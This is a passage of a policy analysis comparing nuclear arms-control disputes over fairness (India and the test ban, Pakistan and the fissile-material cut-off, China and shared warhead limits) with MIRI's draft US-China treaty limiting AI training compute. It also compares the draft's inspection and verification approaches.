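Many of the governments that voted for the test-ban treaty shared India's complaint. But most of them had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a test ban took nothing more from them and restrained the five powers a little. In 1995 they had also agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, partly in return for a promise of a test ban by 1996. Their signatures are weak evidence that equal rules had persuaded them, because a government with no weapons programme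 could sign and still think the freeze unfair.

### The 1998 tests

Other diplomats doubted that India's objection was about fairness. RFE/RL (1996) reported that Stephen Ledogar, the American disarmament ambassador, called India insincere and said it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said that when Pakistan had proposed a zone free of nuclear weapons in South Asia, or mutual inspections, India had replied that it could accept only global measures that also bound the nuclear powers. The test ban was such a measure, Akram said, and India was now rejecting that too. Pakistan was willing to send the treaty to the General Assembly despite its faults. But it has not signed either, and Akram promised a "matching response" to any Indian escalation, according to the United Nations' *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty,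 Disarmament Conference Told* (1996).

The timing of India's arguments gives the sceptics some support. In March 1996 its officials were still saying that nuclear weapons were not essential to the country's security. No party could risk looking soft on the treaty in the May election, and the weak coalition that took office in June argued on national security grounds. According to commentary published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Indian hawks mobilised once an agreement looked achievable. They argued that a country between China and Pakistan must not freeze a weapons programme that was still at an early stage.

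India's new government, led by the Hindu nationalist BJP, tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan did the same within weeks. India immediately said it would consider accepting some of the test ban treaty's obligations. In September its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told the United Nations that he wanted to conclude talks on joining so that the treaty could enter into force by September 1999.

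Almost nothing that Ghose had complained about had changed. The treaty still had no disarmament timetable and still allowed simulations, and the United States still had the data from more than 1,000 tests. The important change was that India now had some data of its own. This suggests that the gap in test data did matter to India, but that it wanted only enough tests to trust its weapon, not near parity with the United States. The offer is not conclusive evidence, because India was under sanctions for its tests and had a strong reason to sound cooperative, and it never signed.

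### The test ban in 2026

By July 2026, 188 states had signed the test ban treaty and 179 had ratified it, most recently Tonga. Nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect were still missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel as having signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea as having done neither. Russia, the ninth, ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

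The leading state is thus among those keeping the treaty from taking effect. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia said it withdrew its own ratification because the United States had failed to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russia was in effect claiming equality with the United States by lowering its commitment to the American level.

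Even so, nearly everyone has stopped testing. The CTBTO counts tests on only ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before, and North Korea conducted all of those in this century. Its monitoring network detected every test that North Korea declared. The ban has worked well as a freeze for a treaty that is not in force, and it has kept the nuclear order of 1996 largely intact.

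The ban on nuclear tests is now under strain. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site, and accused Russia of similar tests. Both countries deny it. Arms Control Association material describes the seismic data on the Lop Nur event as inconclusive. An on-site inspection could help resolve this kind of doubt if the test-ban treaty were in force. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". NNSA (2026), the American agency in charge of the warheads, announced that in September it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests.

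If testing resumed, the states with small test records would have the most to learn from it. Kimball calls a return to testing a strategic disaster for the United States because it would probably lead other states to test.

### A cut-off that would stop only the late starters

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making them is the hardest part of a first weapons programme. A treaty against further production would therefore limit each state to the number of weapons it could build from its existing stock. Barnaby's *The need for an effective ban on the production of fissile materials* traces the idea to the Baruch Plan and notes that non-aligned countries asked for a cut-off during the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations in the 1960s.

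In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called by consensus for a "non-discriminatory" and verifiable treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons. Governments chose whichever of two meanings of "non-discriminatory" suited them. A ban on future production applies equally to every state from the day it takes effect, but it also lets a state with hundreds of tonnes of material keep them while a state with almost none must stop producing it.

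Gerald Shannon, a Canadian diplomat, spent the following year seeking terms on which talks could begin. The central dispute, according to the Acronym Institute, was whether the treaty should cover existing stocks of bomb material. Pakistan and many non-aligned countries wanted it to, while the five nuclear powers, Israel and India wanted it to cover only future production. Shannon's mandate of March 1995 left the question open, so any government could raise it once negotiations started.

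India argued that a freeze on tests, where it was far behind, would make past advantages permanent, but it favoured a freeze on bomb material, where its rival Pakistan was behind. Its public statements were not always consistent with this. In September 1996 Ghose complained that a ban on producing bomb material would miss the main problem because so much already existed, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996).

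The Conference on Disarmament set up a committee on the cut-off for a few weeks in 1998 and then let it lapse. In May 2009 it agreed on a programme of work that included negotiations. Pakistan then kept them from starting, which it could do alone because the Conference works by consensus. There is still no treaty. Pakistani officials pointed to India's larger stocks and to a 2008 decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, to let its members sell India civilian nuclear goods. They argued that if India could import uranium for its power stations, it could save its own for bombs.

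### Who has how much

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, publishes the standard estimates of fissile material stocks. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (IPFM, 2026) estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, breaks down the panel's estimates by country for the start of 2024.

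| Tonnes in weapons or available for them | Highly enriched uranium | Plutonium | Still producing for weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 | 88 | No |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 | No |
| France | 25 | 6 | No |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 3.2 | No |
| China | 14 | 2.9 | No |
| Pakistan | 5.3 | 0.58 | Yes |
| India | None counted | 0.7 | Yes |

Russia and the United States own about nine-tenths of each kind of weapons material. All five recognised nuclear powers have stopped producing it, in most cases around the end of the Cold War. A cut-off would take away only their option to restart. India, Pakistan and North Korea would have to stop production, as would Israel, which experts believe still makes plutonium.

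By the table's figures, Pakistan has enough weapons material for about 260 bombs and India for about 90, at the IAEA's rate of eight kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, per bomb. The table therefore does not show the Indian lead that Pakistan complains about.

Pakistan's case depends on a different stock, the roughly 9.9 tonnes of plutonium that India has from the used fuel of its power reactors and keeps outside international safeguards. The panel does not count this plutonium as directly available for weapons, because India intends it as fuel for breeder reactors, which can produce new plutonium as they run. But Friess and colleagues note that plutonium of this grade is usable even in a simple bomb. If India used all of it that way, it could make more than 1,200 additional weapons, though this estimate could be off by more than half in either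 direction. India's 5.7 tonnes of enriched uranium matter less, because they are for submarine reactors and would need further enrichment to make good bombs.

Under a treaty that covered only future production, India could keep its civilian plutonium without inspection and later turn it into weapons, while Pakistan could make no more of its own. This gives Pakistan a real complaint about the gap, though the two countries' present stocks of weapons material do not support it.

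### Ways to count existing stocks

A cut-off treaty could cover existing material without taking away anyone's bombs. The same panel of experts drafted one in 2009 that would also forbid states to make weapons from civilian material or from military material they had declared surplus. The ban would apply to India's power-reactor plutonium, Britain's 117 tonnes of civilian plutonium, and American and Russian surpluses that now depend on looser promises.

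Recent events show why such promises may not be enough. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme for diluting and burying surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry. Russia formally left its plutonium disposal agreement with the United States that October. Old stocks can be as useful to their owners as new production. According to IPFM, for example, France has said openly that it will make new weapons, as necessary, from material released when it reduced its arsenal in the 1990s.

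Pakistan's 2015 proposal went further, calling for balanced reductions in existing stocks, either within a region or worldwide. That would move the treaty from a freeze towards a common ceiling. If no state could hold more weapons plutonium than China, which has about three tonnes, Russia would have to give up some 85 tonnes and the United States about 35. India and Pakistan would give up none and could even add to their stocks.

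Reductions of this kind would be much harder to verify than a halt. Inspectors check a halt by watching known enrichment plants and plutonium factories and looking for hidden ones. To check a ceiling, they would need to know how much material a state had made since the 1940s, and old records are incomplete. The panel's estimate for Russian weapons uranium has a margin of error of 120 tonnes either way, more than 20 times Pakistan's stock. Declarations and access to the plants would narrow that margin, but Russia could still hide a small fraction of its stock that would be enormous compared with Pakistan's.

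An AI halt would similarly leave past gains in place. Trained models and their builders' know-how are like the knowledge gained from nuclear tests, and chips are like stocks of bomb material. An advantage in chips would fade sooner than one in plutonium if nobody could replace the chips, because chips wear out or become obsolete within years, while plutonium lasts for thousands.

### The gap, the rivalry and the value of delay

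India and Pakistan might have refused these treaties even if all states had started with equal arsenals. India has fought wars with both China and Pakistan. Pakistan has a smaller economy and army than India and relies on nuclear weapons to make up the difference, so even equal stocks might not satisfy it. A government in either position has reason to dislike any limit on its arsenal, and objecting that the limit is unfair is more respectable than saying it wants no limit.

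India and Pakistan also gained time by objecting. India carried out its tests less than two years after rejecting the ban. When Pakistan blocked the cut-off talks in 2009, it had one established reactor for making weapons plutonium and was building others. At the start of 2024 it was running four, according to Friess and colleagues. A government playing for time would have acted this way, but so would one that sincerely wanted to close a gap before accepting a freeze.

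After 1996, a government that feared the outcome of treaty talks had good reason to block them before they produced a text. India had tried to stop the finished test ban treaty that year, and the General Assembly had adopted it anyway. Pakistan's refusal to begin negotiating a ban on bomb material is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, even though Shannon's mandate would have let it raise the question of stocks in the talks and it could have withheld its consent at the end.

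The rivalry also makes the gap harder to remove, because each country compares itself with a stronger one. Pakistan has offered to accept any limits that India accepts. India has refused regional limits because they would leave out China, whose stocks are a small fraction of America's. A limit on India low enough to satisfy Pakistan would therefore have to be part of an agreement that also covered the United States and Russia.

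Putting India's civilian plutonium under safeguards would be an easier way to test Pakistan's sincerity. It would remove India's largest advantage without affecting any warheads, and Pakistan would then have to join the talks or give another reason for refusing. But India would have to agree, and it left that plutonium out of the safeguards agreement it signed with the IAEA in February 2009. Three months later, the Conference on Disarmament agreed to start the talks that Pakistan blocked.

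## China's refusal of shared nuclear limits and inspections

India wants any nuclear limits to cover China, but China refuses to share limits with the United States and Russia, each of which has more than eight times as many warheads. China is also the main follower in AI, so its refusals are some of the best evidence of how it might respond to an AI treaty that offered equal limits while it was behind.

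### American and Soviet inspectors at each other's missile sites

Rival nuclear powers have accepted the same limit and the same inspections before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, it was the superpowers' first agreement to use extensive on-site inspection. The Soviet Union had more missiles to give up. By May 1991 it had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, according to FAS, while inspectors from the other country watched. Both still had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so the uneven cut left neither side far behind.

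The United States and the Soviet Union found it harder to agree on inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that earlier treaties covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. Intermediate-range nuclear (INF) missiles were smaller and travelled on mobile launchers, often at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of almost any site connected with missiles. Soviet officials thought the Americans would use the visits to study weapons that the treaty did not ban. American officials came to fear that Soviet inspectors would do the same with American stealth technology and radar, and decided they could not accept their own proposal.

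From 1986 the United States asked for much less. Inspectors would have access to one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviets could have hidden some violations from this system, but American officials judged it good enough. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would hardly affect the military balance.

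### The American invitation and Fu Cong's condition

By 2020, the main remaining limit on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons was New START, a 2010 treaty due to expire in February 2021. President Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. Writing early in 2020 in *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China*, Zhao (2020) saw no chance that Beijing would change its long-held views in time.

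When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June, the Americans drew attention to China's absence. Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, replied on 8 July that it was unrealistic to expect China to join, given the difference in the size of the arsenals. But he said China would gladly take part the next day if the United States was "ready to come down to the Chinese level", adding that he knew this would not happen, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*. The Associated Press (2020) reported that Fu also called the American pressure a ploy to avoid signing a new deal with Russia.

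The State Department said it welcomed China's willingness to talk. On 10 July another Chinese official dismissed the three-way talks as a "political trick" (Huang, *US 'trilateral negotiations' a 'political trick'*, 2020).

The gap Fu cited was very large. The table compares SIPRI's estimates for January 2020 with its estimates for January 2026, which appear in Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026).

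| Total warheads, including retired ones | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,800 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 6,375 | 5,420 |
| China | 320 | 620 |
| American warheads for each Chinese one | 18 | 8 |

None of three possible equal rules suited both governments. Fu was describing a common ceiling at China's level, which would have required the United States to give up about 5,500 warheads and China none. A freeze would have kept the American lead at 18 to one. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed long-range warheads for each side would have allowed China, which had no deployed warheads by SIPRI's count, the build-up that Washington wanted to prevent.

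Fu risked little by making the offer, because he expected the United States to refuse. If Washington had accepted, China would have been limited to about 320 warheads, and its arsenal has since nearly doubled. An official who knew of plans to expand could have made the same offer, so it does not show that Fu sincerely wanted parity.

A ceiling that low would also have needed much stricter inspection, because a hundred hidden warheads would add nearly a third to an arsenal of 320 but less than 2% to one of 5,800.

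### After New START

The United States and Russia extended New START once, and it expired in February 2026. Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing its main limits while the two countries worked on a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). China's refusal to accept limits had become one of the United States' reasons for dropping its own. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that included China. *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump* (Cook, 2026) quotes another American official who said that extending the treaty would not have benefited the United States and pointed to China's build-up.

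China's argument about numbers is weaker than it was in 2020, but still reasonable. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many usable ones as the United States or Russia has now. But Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either country, so a treaty that counted those launchers would rank China first. AI negotiators would also have to choose what to count, since China is much closer to the United States in models than in chips.

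Beijing's public answer stayed the same until the autumn. On 16 October 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, as 孟 reported in *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应* (2026). She said the United States had a special responsibility to disarm first.

China showed signs of softening its position a month later, when Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held their countries' first three-way summit in Shenzhen. That morning Trump told Fox News that the Chinese say they will stop building if the United States gives up 2,000 weapons. In a statement before the meeting, Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks. Both details come from the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

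If Trump's account is accurate, China is now asking for much less than it did before. It would freeze its arsenal in return for an American cut of 2,000 warheads, which would still leave the United States with about 3,000, nearly five times as many as China. More than 1,000 of the current American warheads are retired and awaiting dismantlement, so if those counted towards the cut, the United States would lose fewer than 1,000 usable ones.

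The evidence for this is thin. Trump was speaking in a television interview and paraphrasing a private exchange, and Xi's omission may mean little. The summit declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but contains no limits or inspections. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders announced no arms control talks and that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

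China has not been forthcoming about inspection either. In October 2026, CNN reported that American officials had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear test sites with China, and that China had proposed reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied making any such proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

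The gap is probably only part of the reason for China's refusal. Feng (2026) writes in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* that China's leaders believe American arms control proposals are meant to hold back their military modernisation. China began nuclear talks with the United States in 2023 but suspended them in 2024 because Washington had sold more arms to Taiwan, a dispute that fairer limits would not have resolved.

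### What inspectors could learn about a small arsenal

China's public objection is about the size of the arsenals, but inspections would pose a separate problem for the weaker side, because a country with few warheads depends more on hiding them. If an attacker found and destroyed 90% of an arsenal of 320 warheads, 32 would survive. The same success rate against 5,800 would leave 580, enough to devastate the attacker.

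Kristensen and Korda think China keeps nearly all its warheads in central and regional storage, separately from the missiles that would carry them. An accurate inspection report could therefore give an attacker a short list of targets. This danger shrinks as China builds more weapons and puts more of them on submarines, so China might accept inspection more readily after its build-up.

Inspections can also reveal weakness. Coe and Vaynman describe how, between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that general disarmament would have required. Its navy warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. A minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help France against a German attack, and if French inspectors saw how little it had, France might stop believing the promise.

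Stronger states also had secrets to protect. In the same period, US officials feared that Japan would learn too much from inspections about American defences in the Philippines.

### Coe and Vaynman's account of why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman argue that this conflict between openness and safety is the main reason governments so rarely agree to limit arms. Fear of cheating, they say, cannot explain it alone, because a government could let the other side look wherever it liked. In their model one state might arm in secret and another tries to find out. A deal without inspectors can work only if

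δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is what the cheater would gain from new weapons, compared with its position after punishment. λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, and k is the programme's cost. S, on the left, is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is the most that one can offer the other for complying. The cheater loses this reward if its programme succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the other side detects the programme first, which has probability τ. The factor δ, which is below 1, discounts future gains and losses.

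Inspections raise the chance of catching a state that cheats. If inspectors learned nothing else, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors may also learn how to attack the inspected country, and beyond some level of access, their own state would gain more from using that knowledge than from keeping the deal. Suppose cheating is unattractive only if inspectors have at least a 60% chance of catching it. If the access needed for a 40% chance already makes an attack attractive, no inspection system is acceptable to both states. If an attack becomes attractive only at the level of access that gives an 80% chance, any system with a chance between 60% and 80% would work.

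The theory fits the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. Battleships took years to build and were impossible to hide, so governments could limit them without admitting inspectors. Governments could not limit aircraft this way, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers.

Iraq in the 1990s is a harsher example. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed United Nations inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. The inspectors wanted access to palaces where he lived and to the office that guarded him, which had also hidden the weapons. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was still hiding something.

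Coe and Vaynman's evidence on Britain and Iraq is strong because it includes cabinet papers and recordings of Saddam's private meetings. Their broader claim, that the same conflict explains a substantial share of all arms control failures, is less certain because they chose the cases and governments often have several reasons to refuse at once, as Stalin did in 1946. China's reasons are even harder to establish without similar access to its internal records.

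### Whose secrets would AI inspectors expose?

Like battleships, large AI data centres take a long time to build, and satellites can see them. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that governments do not want to give up the valuable civilian ones.

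Inspection can be made less intrusive by limiting more than the dangerous activity. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been much easier to check than a limit on military vehicles but would have meant giving up cars and lorries. Similarly, a cap on every large training run, whatever its purpose, would be easier to check than a limit on dangerous runs alone, but it would also restrict civilian ones.

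China would probably have more to fear from inspectors in data centres. Besides finding smuggled chips, they would learn how many advanced chips China has and how well its domestically made ones work. As with the British stocks, this information might show other governments that China was weaker than they had thought. Inspectors would add less to what Washington already knows about where the largest sites are. China is also a more closed society, so any visit would tell outsiders more than a similar visit in the United States.

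The American side would have more to lose from laboratory inspections, since one theft of model weights could wipe out its lead, though China's chip shortage would limit how widely it could use a stolen model. American spies would gain less because Chinese developers already publish the weights of many of their best models. Training methods are also worth stealing, and companies in both countries keep many of them secret.

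Both governments could therefore resist equal inspection, Beijing because of its chips and Washington because of its laboratories. Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both states can arm and both admit inspectors, so either state could block a deal it found unsafe. The INF negotiators avoided this problem by limiting what inspectors could see, and AI researchers have proposed ways to check training runs without revealing the models.

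International inspectors might also help if they reported only whether a country was complying. Both governments would have to trust them to keep everything else secret, and the CIA's reported use of the inspections in Iraq gives China reason to doubt them. American companies would worry about Chinese spies on the same teams. If the United States then refused inspectors entry to its laboratories to protect its models, it would have a real security reason, but China could fairly complain that the leading AI state had exempted itself from the rules.

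## A draft treaty with the same AI training limits for the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, would set the same training limits for the United States and China and require each to admit the other's inspectors. MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods. The draft would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. Real diplomacy is nowhere near such a treaty. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials were exploring a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).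 But the draft's fifteen articles are specific enough to test against the cartel charge.

### How large a training run the draft allows

The limits depend on how many operations a training run takes, and they are the same in every member state.

| Size of run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips | Time on 10,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days | Up to 17 minutes |
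| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years | 17 minutes to 28 hours |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Over 2 years | Over 28 hours |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Over 73 days | Over 2.8 hours |

The draft measures chips in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. MIRI assumes that a cheater would use 8-bit numbers and get half the chips' top speed, which it calls realistic but optimistic. Each chip then does 990 trillion useful operations a second, and 16 of them do about 1.58 × 10^16. The time to reach the monitoring threshold is therefore

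10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. With 16-bit numbers, both times would double.

The draft sets the limit for unmonitored clusters at 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Larger clusters would have to be kept in declared, monitored buildings. Someone training a model on 16 unmonitored chips could cross the threshold for monitored training in a week, but would need two years to reach the threshold for banned training.

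Better algorithms would shorten that time, so the draft restricts research. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years of such progress, 16 chips could produce in 81 days a model that now takes them two years.

### What the leaders may keep

The ban starts far below the amount of training compute that companies in both countries already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about three times the permitted maximum, and its successor DeepSeek-R1 used about four times. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B used about five times the maximum, and GPT-4 used about 20 times. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. About 30 were above 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

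Owners could keep using all their existing models. The notes to the draft describe running existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of monitored chips, and in a later post MIRI calls it "fair game" to run today's models. Owners could also keep adjusting these models, within a limit of 10^23 FLOP for each further training run. The treaty text does not specify whether several such runs on one model would count together toward the limit, which matters most to whoever has the best models to improve.

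Under Article XIII, member countries do not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Anyone can still download open-weight models, and companies would presumably keep selling access to the rest, but the owners would set the terms.

The draft sets a common ceiling for new training runs and freezes finished models. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, and Chinese developers the chance to catch up, so MIRI's statement that its plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" is only partly true.

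The ceiling reduces the value of the American lead in chips. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $31 million at MIRI's 2025 price, could complete the largest permitted run in 12 days. China can easily afford that, and so can many smaller countries. But the United States could still run existing models for far more users than China, and if the treaty collapsed, it could train large new models sooner.

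The draft does little to even out the supply of chips. Sales between members would have a presumption of approval, but no member would have to sell, so the United States could keep its export controls. Both countries would have to consent to any transfer of chipmaking equipment, so the United States could stop China from buying the Dutch machines it needs for advanced chips, and China could block deliveries to American factories.

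The draft also restricts research on better chips and on "advancements" in making them. China is still trying to reproduce manufacturing steps that companies elsewhere mastered years ago. If the restriction covers that work, it would preserve a gap in chipmaking that is much larger than the gap in AI models. The draft doesn't specify whether it does, and a Chinese negotiator would probably want that settled before signing.

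### American inspectors in China and Chinese inspectors in America

The United States and China would both accept limits and inspection from the start, unlike under the Baruch Plan. Within 120 days, each member would bring its larger clusters into declared sites and register them with a new Coalition Technical Body. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Members would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to a declared data centre.

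The deadline looks optimistic even by MIRI's figures. In an appendix to the draft, MIRI expects authorities to register clusters of 10,000 or more H100s on the first day, but clusters of about 16 only in the second year.

Some chips would escape detection. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s using satellite images and data on electricity use, but the evidence for that figure is thin. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to monitor and enforce AI agreements, acknowledges that its own figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis. It also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

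MIRI's post on cheating gives a rough guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would stay hidden, and expresses hope that this is too few to matter. But if a government connected even 10,000 of them, it could reach the banned level of training compute in 28 hours and a hundred times that level in about four months. The danger therefore depends largely on whether the hidden chips are in one place or scattered among many owners.

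The draft provides for inspectors, cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic inside declared data centres. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to see if the results matched. They could also require slow connections between chips. Training needs chips to exchange much more data than answering users' questions does, so slow connections can prevent training while allowing ordinary use.

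For any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to show the Technical Body all its code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector on site would then both have to approve the run in writing. A Chinese official could therefore stop a run in Texas, a far greater concession than any the United States has offered the IAEA.

Access would be lighter at sites that matter for national security. Foreign inspectors might see less of a military data centre, for example, and rely more on automated checks. MIRI admits that this could weaken support for the treaty if governments see it as unfair. The Technical Body would set the terms, not the inspected government. But the United States and China could each veto its decisions, so each could probably protect its own sites.

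### Challenge inspections that either power can block

The weakest part of the inspection system is the procedure for suspected hidden sites. Any member could request a challenge inspection, but an Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory, which an accused country cannot do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

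If the council approved an inspection, the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. It would have a say over who was on the team and would not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Congress could narrow the inspectors' powers further, as it did with chemical inspections.

MIRI expects the two powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies, and Article X requires the Technical Body to pass them everything it learns. Refusing an inspection would also be a warning sign. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same training limits but has a stricter inspection rule, which lets a majority of a 15-member council order a challenge inspection even if the suspected country objects.

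Research would be harder to check than chips. The draft suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in companies. In MIRI's example, OpenAI gives up research and only builds products around existing models, with auditors from both governments on its premises. MIRI says it does not yet have a good working definition of the research it wants to restrict. It cites an early study in which about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so monitoring large clusters would miss most such work.

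*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people could misuse verification mechanisms. The interviews are an obvious risk, since they would show a rival government which researchers know the most.

### What each method of checking would reveal to a rival

Inspectors who read code and training data learn much more than whether a country is complying, but other methods reveal less. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper with several Chinese co-authors, discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

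| Approach | An example | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors read a developer's code and visit its data centre | Training methods, data, and the number and quality of chips |
| Proof | A developer proves mathematically that a run stayed below 10^24 FLOP | Little beyond the truth of that claim |
| Infrastructure | Devices in a data centre measure what its chips are doing | The size and use of the site, but little about training methods |

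Oversight needs the least new technology but exposes the most secrets. The MIRI draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices away, but an expert who has read a training program can remember how it works.

Proof relies on cryptography. According to Lawfare, one country can run an agreed program on its private data and show a rival the result. The rival can be certain that the program ran correctly on the right data without seeing any of it. This method also has support outside the United States. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong points out that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. But a proof covers only the computation that a developer submits, so it cannot rule out a second data centre elsewhere.

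Infrastructure for counting and tracking chips can make it harder to leave some out. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres and that would protect private information. But a system that accounts for every chip must reveal how many there are, including those smuggled into China. MIRI thinks smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country.

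China also has reason to be wary of where such tools come from. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where chips are, who uses them and for what. Most of these methods could be in place within about a year. They are meant mainly to enforce American export controls, but according to the paper they could also help monitor international agreements. Beijing would be more likely to trust equipment that its own engineers helped design, and Shih and colleagues recommend research that both countries can trust.

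None of this is ready for a treaty. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, and Cankaya calls the proposed system a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The MIRI draft could lead to the same result, because it requires members to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check well enough. The United States has far more computing power than China and would lose more from a shutdown. American companies might then have to either leave their data centres idle or let Chinese inspectors in.

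### A council of two

The draft treats the United States and China almost identically, but gives other members much less power. As the two council members, the United States and China would appoint the head of the Technical Body, set its budget and veto its decisions. They could also amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. Other members could suggest amendments, which the council could ignore. The council may admit new members, but MIRI describes it as consisting of the United States and China "initially and perhaps ultimately".

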